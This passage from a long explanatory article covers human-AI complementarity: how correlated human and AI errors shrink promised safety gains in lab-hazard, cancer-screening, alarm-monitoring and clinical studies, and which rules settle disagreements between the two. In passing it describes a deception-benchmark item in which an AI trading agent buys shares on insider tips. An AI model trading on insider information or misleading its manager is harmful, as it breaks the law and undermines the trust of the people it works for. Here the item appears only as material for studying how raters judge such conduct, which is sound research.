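The human raters did best on the robot tasks, but on those tasks they and Sonnet failed together three and a half times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On the questions about when a law or medical guideline justifies treating groups differently, the errors were close to independent, although 58 items are too few to be sure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, also found that the overlap varied between tasks.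 Human and AI errors hardly overlapped on a data set called Hidden Agenda. The study found relatively few cases in which a human could correct the AI, so the researchers regard identifying those cases as the main difficulty.

Researchers who compare people with image classifiers usually report Cohen's kappa instead of φ, following Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. Kappa counts how often the two are both right or both wrong, and compares this with the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

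κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the table of 3,957 items, kappa is also about 0.39. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image classifiers on pictures unlike their training images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for classifiers and people. The errors of the inspector and classifier on a casting line may therefore overlap too, though neither study looked at castings.

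Both measures are imprecise when the sample is small. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the difference between people and image classifiers is probably real, but that published kappas are too noisy to rank the classifiers. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned language models, working together, with a majority vote of experts on only 89 management pitches. The models and the experts were both right on 24 pitches and both wrong on 20, while only the models were right on 32 and only the experts on 13. These counts give a φ of 0.03, which suggests that the errors are independent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.24. By comparison, the estimate of 0.41 from 3,163 items has an interval of about 0.38 to 0.44.

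The 0.41 estimate may not apply elsewhere, despite its narrow interval. The raters were online workers, not specialists in deception or robot safety. Shi and colleagues also chose data sets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, because humans can add little to a nearly perfect model. If an AI is wrong on only 5 per cent of cases, humans cannot correct it on 12.7 per cent.

### What overlap does to a promised safety gain

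*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the parallel-reliability formula to argue that an imperfect AI can make a laboratory much safer. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well language models recognise laboratory hazards. The test's creators judged current models unsafe to deploy, partly because none scored above 70 per cent at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a model working alongside a researcher should not be judged as if it worked alone. If the researcher finds 80 per cent of hazards and the AI finds 70 per cent, a hazard goes unnoticed only when both miss it, which by Radpour's figures happens 6 per cent of the time.

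The 6 per cent is 0.20 × 0.30, so it assumes independent errors. Rearranging the definition of φ gives the joint miss rate for any degree of overlap:

b = h × a + φ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

For illustration only, this example uses the φ of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured. The square root is √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.183, so the joint miss rate becomes 0.06 + 0.41 × 0.183 = 0.135, or 13.5 per cent, more than twice the original 6 per cent. The same calculation for all three of Radpour's scenarios gives the following results.

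| Scenario | Human finds | AI finds | Both miss, independent | Both miss, φ = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested human, weaker AI | 80% | 60% | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Rested human, average AI | 80% | 70% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Tired human, average AI | 50% | 70% | 15.0% | 24.4% |

The AI is still useful. With its help, a rested researcher who misses 20 hazards in 100 would miss 13.5, about a third fewer. But the researcher would find 6.5 more hazards per 100, not 14, and a laboratory would want to know which figure is closer to the truth when deciding whether the tool justifies its cost and false alarms.

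Nobody has measured φ for researchers and language models looking for laboratory hazards, and it could be lower than 0.41. Radpour asserts that the errors of an advisory AI are largely uncorrelated with human lapses, pointing out that people miss hazards because they are tired, absorbed in another task or used to a risky routine, and that a language model doesn't tire. This is a good argument for some misses. If a researcher overlooks an unlabelled bottle only because of fatigue, the AI is as likely to notice that bottle as any other. The argument is weaker for a hazard that is hard to see even for a rested researcher, or one that nobody mentioned in the description given to the AI. Radpour doesn't measure the correlation but recommends that future benchmarks do so.

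The same φ increases the rate of shared errors by a larger factor when both parties rarely make errors. In the earlier casting example, the inspector missed 10 per cent of cracks and the classifier missed 5 per cent, so both would miss 0.5 per cent if their errors were independent. A φ of 0.41 raises this to 3.2 per cent, more than six times as many.

The formula also assumes that the operator acts on every correct flag. Ignoring one is a wrong override, meaning that the operator rejects the AI's answer when it was correct. If the operator ignores a share g of the correct flags on hazards that they had missed themselves, the miss rate becomes

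miss rate = b + g × (h − b)

If the researcher in the 80 and 70 per cent example ignores 30 per cent of such flags, the miss rate rises from 6 to 10.2 per cent with independent errors, and from 13.5 to 15.5 per cent with a φ of 0.41. If the researcher ignores half of them, the rates are 13 and 16.8 per cent. A researcher who ignores them all misses 20 per cent, the same as without the AI. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts, but the published figures do not account for this.

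Laboratory experiments suggest that people often ignore good advice. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. The researchers compared the results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their evidence, one of them optimal. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, made a similar comparison with an aid that also reported how certain it was. The people with the aid performed poorly, close to what the least efficient models predicted, and used the aid's evidence less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's. Judging coloured dots carries no risk, so researchers facing real hazards may respond differently.

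### Why errors overlap without any contact

In the error table, the operator and the AI judge separately, so neither can mislead the other. Their errors can still coincide because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi analysed this for breast-cancer screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). A computer program marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a specialist, the reader, decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The reader is meant to examine the X-ray unaided before looking at the program's marks. The signs of a cancer then go unnoticed only if the reader and the program both miss them, though the reader may still misjudge a feature that one of them has found.

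Strigini and colleagues wrote the chance that both miss the signs as

P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance is taken across cases. It is positive if the program and the reader tend to miss the same cases. This can happen even if the program's result does not influence the reader on any film.

Strigini and colleagues divided cancers into easy ones (90 per cent of those met in practice) and difficult ones (the other 10 per cent). In their illustrative figures, the program misses 7 per cent of the easy cancers and 41 per cent of the difficult ones. Suppose a reader working separately misses 15 per cent of the easy cancers and 65 per cent of the difficult ones.

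| Cancers | Share | Program misses | Reader misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 15% | 0.07 × 0.15 = 1.05% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 65% | 0.41 × 0.65 = 26.65% |
| All | 100% | 10.4% | 20% | 3.6% |

Human and AI errors are independent within each group of cancers, easy and difficult. Yet 3.6 per cent of all cancers are missed by both, whereas multiplying the overall miss rates gives 0.104 × 0.20, or 2.1 per cent. The difference, about 1.5 points, is the covariance. It arises entirely from mixing easy and difficult cancers, and it would be zero if either the human or the AI had the same miss rate in both groups.

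The mix of cases in a test therefore affects the measured overlap. Screening trials often include a larger share of cancers than the screened population, where fewer than 1 in 100 people have one, and the share of those cancers that are difficult may differ too. If difficult cancers made up 20 per cent of cancers in the example instead of 10, the share that both parties miss would be 6.2 per cent. A hospital can recalculate this share for its own patients if it knows the miss rates for each group, not just the overall φ, and if readers behave the same way in the new setting.

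The covariance can also be negative, in which case the program does best on the cancers that readers find hardest. Strigini and colleagues point out that such a program could be very useful even if it were much worse than readers at detecting most other cancers. In the example, a program that found every difficult cancer but missed 30 per cent of the easy ones would miss 27 per cent overall, compared with 10.4 per cent for the original program. Together, it and the reader would miss 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.15, or about 4.1 per cent, almost as few as with the original program. If it missed 20 per cent of the easy cancers, it would still miss more than the original program when used alone, but it and the reader would together miss 2.7 per cent, fewer than with the original.

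Human and AI errors also tend to overlap when both rely on the same information, because the same cues can mislead both. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the human and the AI each form a judgement by adding up cues from a common pool, and an overlap coefficient measures how much of the AI's evidence the human already has. In the failing-lamp example, where the inspector and the classifier both work from one photograph, one way to reduce the overlap is to give the inspector the casting itself.

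Engineers have studied the same problem in control rooms and aircraft, where an automatic alarm monitors a process and an operator checks the process when the alarm sounds. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the alarm and the operator as observers of two partly correlated noisy channels. In signal-detection theory, an observer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence when a fault is present and when it is absent, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If faults are present half the time and the observer has no bias towards either answer, an observer with a d′ of 2 is right in about 84 per cent of cases.

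Two observers with a d′ of 2 and independent noise can in principle reach a d′ of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 by pooling their evidence, which raises accuracy to about 92 per cent. If the noise in their evidence has a correlation r, the best they can do is

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + r))

With r at 0.5, this is 2.31, or about 88 per cent right, so half the potential gain is lost. With r at 1, the second observer adds nothing. (r measures correlation in the underlying evidence, not in the errors, which φ measures.) *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates the best result when the aid gives only a yes or a no. The gain is largest when the operator and the aid are similarly sensitive, but it is smaller than pooling would allow because a yes or no discards detail. These calculations assume uncorrelated information, so their results are upper limits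 for workplaces where the operator and the aid watch the same instruments.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how shared information affects the performance of people working with an automatic alarm. Participants used the alarm to help them watch for abnormal states of a system while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The information available to the participant and the alarm was independent, partly independent or dependent. As it became more dependent, their combined sensitivity fell. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information was more dependent, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably more typical of real life.

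Engineers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods also concluded from their model that this setting is not generally the best for the alarm and operator together, because the operator monitors differently depending on how often the alarm sounds and how much other work there is. They expected large gains from choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

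Some apparent overlap comes from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and both parties are right, the table records both as wrong. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, so they are both wrong on 1 per cent of cases. If 5 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, they will seem to be both wrong on 5 per cent. Shi and colleagues required at least 90 per cent of the labels in their data sets to be correct, which still allows this effect. They also mention a robot task, "slice the potato without guidance", whose official answer is debatable. Experts should therefore recheck a sample of the cases recorded as wrong for both parties before a designer concludes that nobody can catch those errors.

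### When the operator sees the AI's answer

Once operators see the AI's output, their error rate can depend on whether the AI was right. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would follow the intended procedure, since looking at the film and the program's marks together is quicker. They built a second model for this case. For each class of cancers, it uses the program's miss rate and two miss rates for the reader, one for when the program marked the relevant features and one for when it didn't.

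| Cancers | Share in practice | Program misses | Reader misses if program marked it | Reader misses if program did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

In the easy group, the program marks 93 per cent of cancers. Readers miss 14 per cent of those and 18 per cent of the rest, for a miss rate of 14.3 per cent. Their miss rate is 60.5 per cent in the difficult group and 18.9 per cent over all cancers. Cutting the program's misses tenfold on the difficult cancers would lower the readers' overall miss rate to 17.1 per cent. The same improvement on the easy cancers would lower it only to 18.7 per cent, even though they are nine times as common, because the program's marks make little difference to readers there. Even a program that never missed a cancer would leave the rate at 16.6 per cent unless readers also changed how they judged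 the marked features.

Strigini and colleagues define an "importance index" as the difference between the reader's miss rate when the program fails and when it succeeds, which is 50 percentage points for difficult cancers and 4 for easy ones. The index seems to measure how much the program's success matters to the reader, but they warn that it can mislead. If the difficult group contains some cancers that both the reader and the program usually find and others that both usually miss, readers will do worse where the program fails even if they never look at its marks. Separating the program's influence from shared difficulty requires readers to judge the same cases with and without the AI's output.

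Shi and colleagues made that comparison with two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet proposed three possible answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose among them. The answers were shown in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Human accuracy | Unassisted | Assisted |
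|---|---|---|
| Three proposed answers (Sonnet), all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three proposed answers, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Divided question (Gemini), all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Divided question, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell by about two-fifths on items the AI got wrong. On items the AI got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the proposed answers and 11.5 points with the divided questions. With Sonnet's proposed answers, the raters' errors also overlapped more with Sonnet's. The share of items both got wrong rose from 22.0 to about 27.6 per cent, and φ rose from about 0.39 to about 0.62, close to the 0.60 between the two language models. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and the assisted raters' answers would have been right on about 72.4 per cent of items, down from 78.0.

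One item concerned an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Three other raters saw proposed answers that included both "deceptive" and "not deceptive", with reasons. All three chose "deceptive", but they reported less confidence than the unassisted raters. Such errors were common. On the deception data set, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. When questions were divided into smaller ones, the model often left little for the rater to do. For example, it answered 96 per cent of the smaller questions itself on the cultural-knowledge items.

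These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But a difference in skill alone wouldn't easily explain the result, because less skilled raters should do worse on all kinds of items, and the assisted raters did better where the model was right. The figures also compare raters with the answers the models gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two data sets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting.

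The unassisted judgements retain more of the human corrections, but a designer then needs a way to identify those corrections. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, adjustment and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the chosen answers averaged 0.3 points below those of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the rules relied on the model's confidence, which distinguishes right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were compared, its stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 items that the human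 raters had judged correctly. A rule that compared Sonnet's consistency with the raters' kept Sonnet's answer on all 39.

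## Settling disagreements between human and AI

When an inspector calls a casting cracked and the classifier calls it sound, the combination rule decides which answer stands. If the rule only matters in such disputed cases, a simple count shows whether the pair gains from it. The operator makes a right override by rejecting a wrong AI answer, and a wrong override by rejecting a correct one. The operator can also give up their own answer for the AI's. A correct adoption replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a harmful adoption does the opposite. Over any set of cases,

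pair's right answers − AI's right answers = right overrides − wrong overrides

pair's right answers − operator's right answers = correct adoptions − harmful adoptions

When the operator and the AI agree, the pair gives the same answer, so those cases don't affect how the pair's accuracy compares with that of either one alone. The pair therefore beats the AI exactly when the operator's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones, and it beats the operator exactly when correct adoptions of the AI's answer outnumber harmful ones. Both conditions must hold for complementarity, which means that the pair beats both the operator and the AI.

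### Eight ways a case can end

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds a general framework on this kind of count. For each case, the framework records whether the operator's unaided answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right, which gives eight patterns. The paper applies it to seven sets of clinical data, all from studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The table shows the counts for knee lesions on MRI scans and for video clips of colorectal lesions.

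| Operator at first | AI | Final decision | Pattern | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error stands | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Shared error corrected | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct adoption | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful adoption | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right override | 202 | 954 |
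| Right | Right | Wrong | Agreed right answer abandoned | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreed right answer stands | 947 | 6,464 |

The radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, which put them 36 decisions behind it. They also changed 12 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, once rightly and 11 times wrongly, so their total shortfall was 46 decisions out of 1,548. Their final decisions were right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for their first answers and 80.2 per cent for the AI, so they achieved augmentation without complementarity.

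Endoscopists judging colorectal clips were right 80.2 per cent of the time in their final decisions, compared with 76.9 per cent for their first answers and 72.9 per cent for the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they overrode it correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and adopted its answer correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. They also changed 418 answers on which they and the AI had agreed, and 245 of those changes were right.

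Campagner and colleagues state the two requirements as probabilities:

Human Correction: P(AI wrong | final decision follows the operator against the AI) > ½

Algorithmic Correction: P(operator wrong | final decision follows the AI against the operator) > ½

On the knee scans, 69 per cent of adoptions were right but fewer than half of overrides were (46 per cent), so Human Correction failed. On the colorectal clips, 79 per cent of overrides and 60 per cent of adoptions were right. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always keeps an answer the operator and the AI agree on, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is more accurate than the operator, Human Correction alone is enough, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the operator.

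The theorem is close to a restatement of the opening count, so it gives a designer something to measure but no method for achieving it. Their more general version also covers changes to agreed answers. Complementarity then requires both of the following:

right overrides − wrong overrides > agreed answers spoiled − agreed errors corrected

correct adoptions − harmful adoptions > agreed answers spoiled − agreed errors corrected

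In a study of spinal X-rays, when the clinicians and the AI had agreed, the clinicians changed 16 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 errors, a net loss of six. Overriding the AI gained 36 correct decisions and adopting its answers gained 33, so clinicians and AI together still did comfortably better than either alone.

### What happened in the seven clinical studies

The counts give the following results for all seven datasets.

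| Dataset | AI used | Operator at first | AI alone | Final decision | Right and wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 and 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 and 102 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 and 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 and 350 |
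| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 and 345 |
| Spinal X-ray | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 and 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 and 251 |

All seven groups of clinicians improved on their own first answers, but only the three that had started out more accurate than the AI also beat it. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found across 106 experiments.

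Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee radiologists' decisions suggest a different problem, because they were willing to overrule the AI but did so almost as readily when they were wrong as when they were right. In disputes, they kept their first answer 91 per cent of the time when it was right and 84 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

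A stronger AI also makes the operator's task harder for a purely arithmetical reason. Let q be the share of disputes in which the operator's first answer is right. To beat the AI, the operator needs

P(keeps answer | it was right) / P(keeps answer | it was wrong) > (1 − q) / q

The knee radiologists were right in 44 per cent of disputes, so to do better than the AI alone they had to keep their right answers more than 1.27 times as often as their wrong ones. Their ratio was only 1.08. The endoscopists judging colorectal clips were right in 58 per cent of disputes, so they needed a ratio above 0.72, and they reached 2.74. If the AI is right in nine disputes out of ten, an operator who keeps every right answer must still give up more than eight in nine of their wrong ones to do better than the AI alone.

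These datasets provide only weak support for general conclusions. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, whose errors may not resemble those of a real product. The thousands of judgements also come from few cases, with 12 images in the X-ray study and 30 cases in each of the three endoscopy studies with simulated AI. Some totals don't match the study descriptions. For example, seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would give 84 judgements, but the published counts add up to 288.

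Even the successful pairs left much of the possible gain unused. On the colorectal clips, at least one of the two, the endoscopist or the AI, was right in 87.0 per cent of cases. The endoscopists' final decisions closed about a third of the gap between their initial accuracy and that figure. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes using this stricter benchmark for work such as diagnosis and triage, where an average can hide errors on individual cases.

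### What two confidence scores cannot settle

One way to settle disagreements is a fixed rule that takes each party's probability and answers yes or no. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that if a deterministic rule of this kind is never less accurate than the least accurate party, it follows the same party in essentially every case. Any other deterministic rule can therefore be less accurate than every party. The theorem assumes that the parties are calibrated. For example, of all the castings to which a calibrated inspector gives a 90 per cent chance of a crack, 90 per cent are cracked.

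This example of 100 castings uses the same construction as their proof. The inspector and the classifier are both perfectly calibrated.

| Castings | True state | Inspector's probability of a crack | Classifier's probability of a crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sound | 90% | 20% |
| 4 | Sound | 20% | 90% |
| 36 | Cracked | 90% | 100% |
| 36 | Cracked | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | Cracked | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | Cracked | 20% | 100% |
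| 18 | Sound | 0% | 0% |

If each party calls a casting cracked when it puts the probability of a crack above 50 per cent, the inspector and the classifier each make five errors. A rule that follows the more confident party makes eight, because it follows whichever party gives 90 per cent in both of the top rows. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55 per cent in those rows and makes the same eight errors. Of the 40 castings to which the inspector gives 90 per cent, 90 per cent are cracked, but none of the four to which the classifier gives 20 per cent is cracked.

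Someone with a record of how past castings turned out could get all 100 right, because each combination of probabilities in the table always goes with the same true state. Peng and colleagues describe this as one way around the theorem. A designer can collect data on how the two parties behave together and learn from it when to trust each one. Independent errors would also help, as they do for juries in Condorcet's theorem, but nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI err independently.

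The theorem also allows one party to make every decision except when the other is completely certain, and a calibrated party that is certain is never wrong. If the inspector decides and the classifier's output overrides that decision only at 0 or 100 per cent confidence, the errors in the example fall from five to four. A confidence of 95 per cent isn't enough for an override. Calibrated certainty is hard to justify for a real classifier, so this arrangement suits obvious mistakes such as a casting recorded under the wrong part number.

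The theorem concerns the worst case, so averaging or following the more confident party may still work well on a particular line. It applies to yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy. Under squared error, the average of the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party. The theorem also doesn't cover an operator who looks at the casting again, because that operator uses more than the two probabilities. For this reason, Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on details of the case.

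### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator who combines the two judgements in their head may mistake agreement for independent confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how much two opinions can add, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of those who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. One flag means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, and two flags mean 83.1 per cent if the errors are independent. But if, when one wrongly flags a healthy patient, the other does too 30 per cent of the time because both react to the same harmless shadow, two flags mean a chance of about 14 per cent. A doctor who still believed the 83 per cent figure might treat many healthy people.

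The same paper calls this mistake correlation neglect and works out when it makes an operator worse off with AI than without. In its model, the operator estimates a quantity, which could be the depth of a crack. Precision is one divided by the variance of the noise, so better evidence has higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τ_H that of the operator's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's cues that the operator already has. The average squared error of an operator who ignores the overlap is

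error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The left-hand term is the error the operator would make if the evidence were independent. The right-hand term is the error added by the overlap. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.7, the model gives these errors.

| AI's precision | Operator alone | AI alone | Pair, ignoring overlap | Pair, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
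| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The weakest AI makes this operator worse, because it adds little new information and the operator counts the shared cues twice. When the AI is as precise as the operator, the two together do better than either alone (complementarity). With the strongest AI, the operator would do better by copying its answer. An operator who allowed for the overlap would beat both the AI alone and the operator alone in every row, so the failures in the table come entirely from how the operator uses the AI's answer.

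More generally, the AI always helps if the operator already has less than half of its cues (λ < 0.5). If the operator has more than half, the AI helps only when its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 in the example. If λ were above 0.75 in the example, the pair would not be the best choice at any level of AI precision.

This is a theoretical result about one specific mistake. Experiments cited in the paper have found that people neglect correlation when they combine sources, but the paper leaves measuring λ in real occupations to future work. The paper recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the operator already has.

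### Using an AI of unknown quality

To allow for overlap correctly, the operator must know how the AI's answers relate to the truth. Often nobody knows this for a new model or a new kind of task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies an operator who can compare the AI's estimates with their own but knows only a minimum for how well the AI tracks the truth. The paper looks for a way to use the AI that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it, as long as the AI meets that minimum.

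An operator can settle a disagreement with an AI by adjusting their own estimate, provided the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the operator's. The operator predicts the AI's estimate from their own, compares the prediction with the AI's actual estimate, and moves their own estimate a small distance in the direction of the difference. The less the operator can assume about the AI's quality, the smaller the move.

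If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × (noise in the operator's estimates / total variation in those estimates)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the operator considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. Suppose δ is 0.5. For an operator to gain safely from an AI they haven't tested, γ must be below 0.3 if noise makes up 60 per cent of the variation in the operator's estimates, and below 0.1 if it makes up 20 per cent. The limit is therefore strictest for the most skilled operators. With enough past cases to show how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, the limit no longer applies, and the operator can use any new information the AI provides.

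Byun and Wilder, using language models from the GPT-5 family, found that human and model errors were positively correlated in both datasets they examined. The correlation was 0.963 on forecasting questions and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The measure itself probably accounts for part of the forecasting correlation, since two cautious forecasters will miss in the same direction whenever an unlikely event happens. Byun and Wilder's cautious method left squared error unchanged on the forecasting questions and cut it by about 3 per cent on the experiments.

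Other prompts told the model to reason differently from people. Only a contrarian prompt on the social science experiments made the correlation negative, at −0.338. It made the model's predictions less accurate, raising squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining them with the human predictions now cut squared error by about 6 per cent. A designer who tested the model alone would therefore have chosen the less useful prompt.

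### Choosing a rule

The designer can now compare the usual rules by how each one treats a dispute.

| Rule | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one party | Work where that party is right in most disputes | Loses everything the other party would have caught |
| Act if either raises the alarm | Costly misses | False alarms accumulate |
| Act only if both raise the alarm | Costly false alarms | Misses accumulate |
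| Weight by confidence or past accuracy | Numerical estimates with good records | Needs data on how both parties err together |
| Send disputes to a third judge | Work where misses and false alarms are both costly | Takes extra staff time and leaves agreed errors in place |

For yes-or-no decisions, each kind of dispute can have its own answer. The plant should scrap a disputed casting when

P(cracked | this kind of dispute) × cost of a miss > P(sound | this kind of dispute) × cost of a false alarm

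In the earlier batch of 10,000 castings, the inspector would flag about 4.5 cracked castings and 364 sound ones that the classifier would not. Scrapping them is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 81 false alarms. The classifier would flag 9.5 cracked castings and 760 sound ones that the inspector would not, with a break-even point of 80. Because the two break-even points are so close, following one party is almost never the best rule. This is why the earlier comparison switched at about 80 from requiring both alarms to acting on either.

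Following one party makes sense when the break-even points are far apart. If the inspector wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of sound castings instead of 4, the break-even point for the inspector's lone alarms would fall to about 20, while the classifier's would be about 83. A plant where a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms should then follow the inspector, acting on the inspector's alarms and ignoring those that only the classifier raises.

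How common the problem is also matters. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both alarms tends to be more accurate when a condition is rare, while acting on either one tends to be more accurate when it is common. If half of the original batch were cracked, acting on either alarm would be better even if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) sets conditions for adopting the strictest verdict, which is the general form of acting when either source raises an alarm. A wrongly strict outcome should do much less harm than a wrongly loose one, the sources should check different things, and the strict outcome should be a temporary hold that a person later reviews. The rule treats a missing or unusable answer as a cautious verdict, so a payment or a casting can't be approved because a classifier crashed. The rule is unsuitable when the strict outcome is itself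 harmful, as when a system withholds an emergency call.

The rule for settling disagreements can affect both how many answers are accepted and how many of those are wrong. In *Theoria* (2026), three AI checkers, with no person involved, decided which answers to 185 difficult problems they could certify as correct. When all three had to approve, they certified 67 answers, two of them wrong. A majority vote certified 109, with seven wrong, and requiring only one approval certified 140, with 15 wrong. The best single checker certified 105, with seven wrong, so the majority vote added only four correct certifications.

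When the output is a number, the plant can take a weighted average of the two estimates. Ferrario derives the best weight for squared error. If neither party is biased, it can be written in terms of the typical size of the operator's error, σ_H, that of the AI's, σ_A, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

operator's weight = (σ_A² − ρσ_Hσ_A) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

Choosing how much weight to give a human's estimate and an AI's requires measuring how correlated their errors are, as well as how accurate each one is. Suppose an inspector's estimates of crack depth are typically off by 2 millimetres and a classifier's by 1 millimetre. If their errors are uncorrelated, the inspector's estimate should get a weight of 0.2 in a weighted average of the two, which reduces the typical error to 0.89 millimetres. If the correlation is 0.5, the inspector's weight should be zero, which means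 using the classifier's estimate alone.

A third judge can settle disagreements without a formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested one version, in which a person and an AI decide independently and a second person settles any disagreement. The study compared this rule with giving the AI's advice to one person, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI was right in a dispute, the tiebreaker often sided with it, while people who received the same correct advice too often kept their own answer. People given the AI's advice were also poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, much as the knee radiologists were.

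The tiebreaker has to be right in disputes more often than the better of the two parties, which means more than 56 per cent of the time for the knee scans and 58 per cent for the colorectal clips. These targets are modest, but disputed cases are often harder than average, so the tiebreaker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether they will meet them. The tiebreaker would have been needed for 33 per cent of the knee readings and 24 per cent of the colorectal ones. In another 13 per cent of the colorectal readings, both parties were wrong and the case would not have reached the tiebreaker.

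Using another AI as the judge is cheaper, but its verdicts need checking too. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a panel of three AI judges disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged a sample of 25 proofs that the panel had passed and the human had failed. It saw neither verdict, and it agreed with the human on 15 and with the panel on 10. A split that close doesn't establish who was right, and a language model may make the same mistakes as the panel. A plant that wants an AI to settle its disputes should first test it on disputed castings that somebody has cut open to check for defects.

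## Dividing the cases between human and AI

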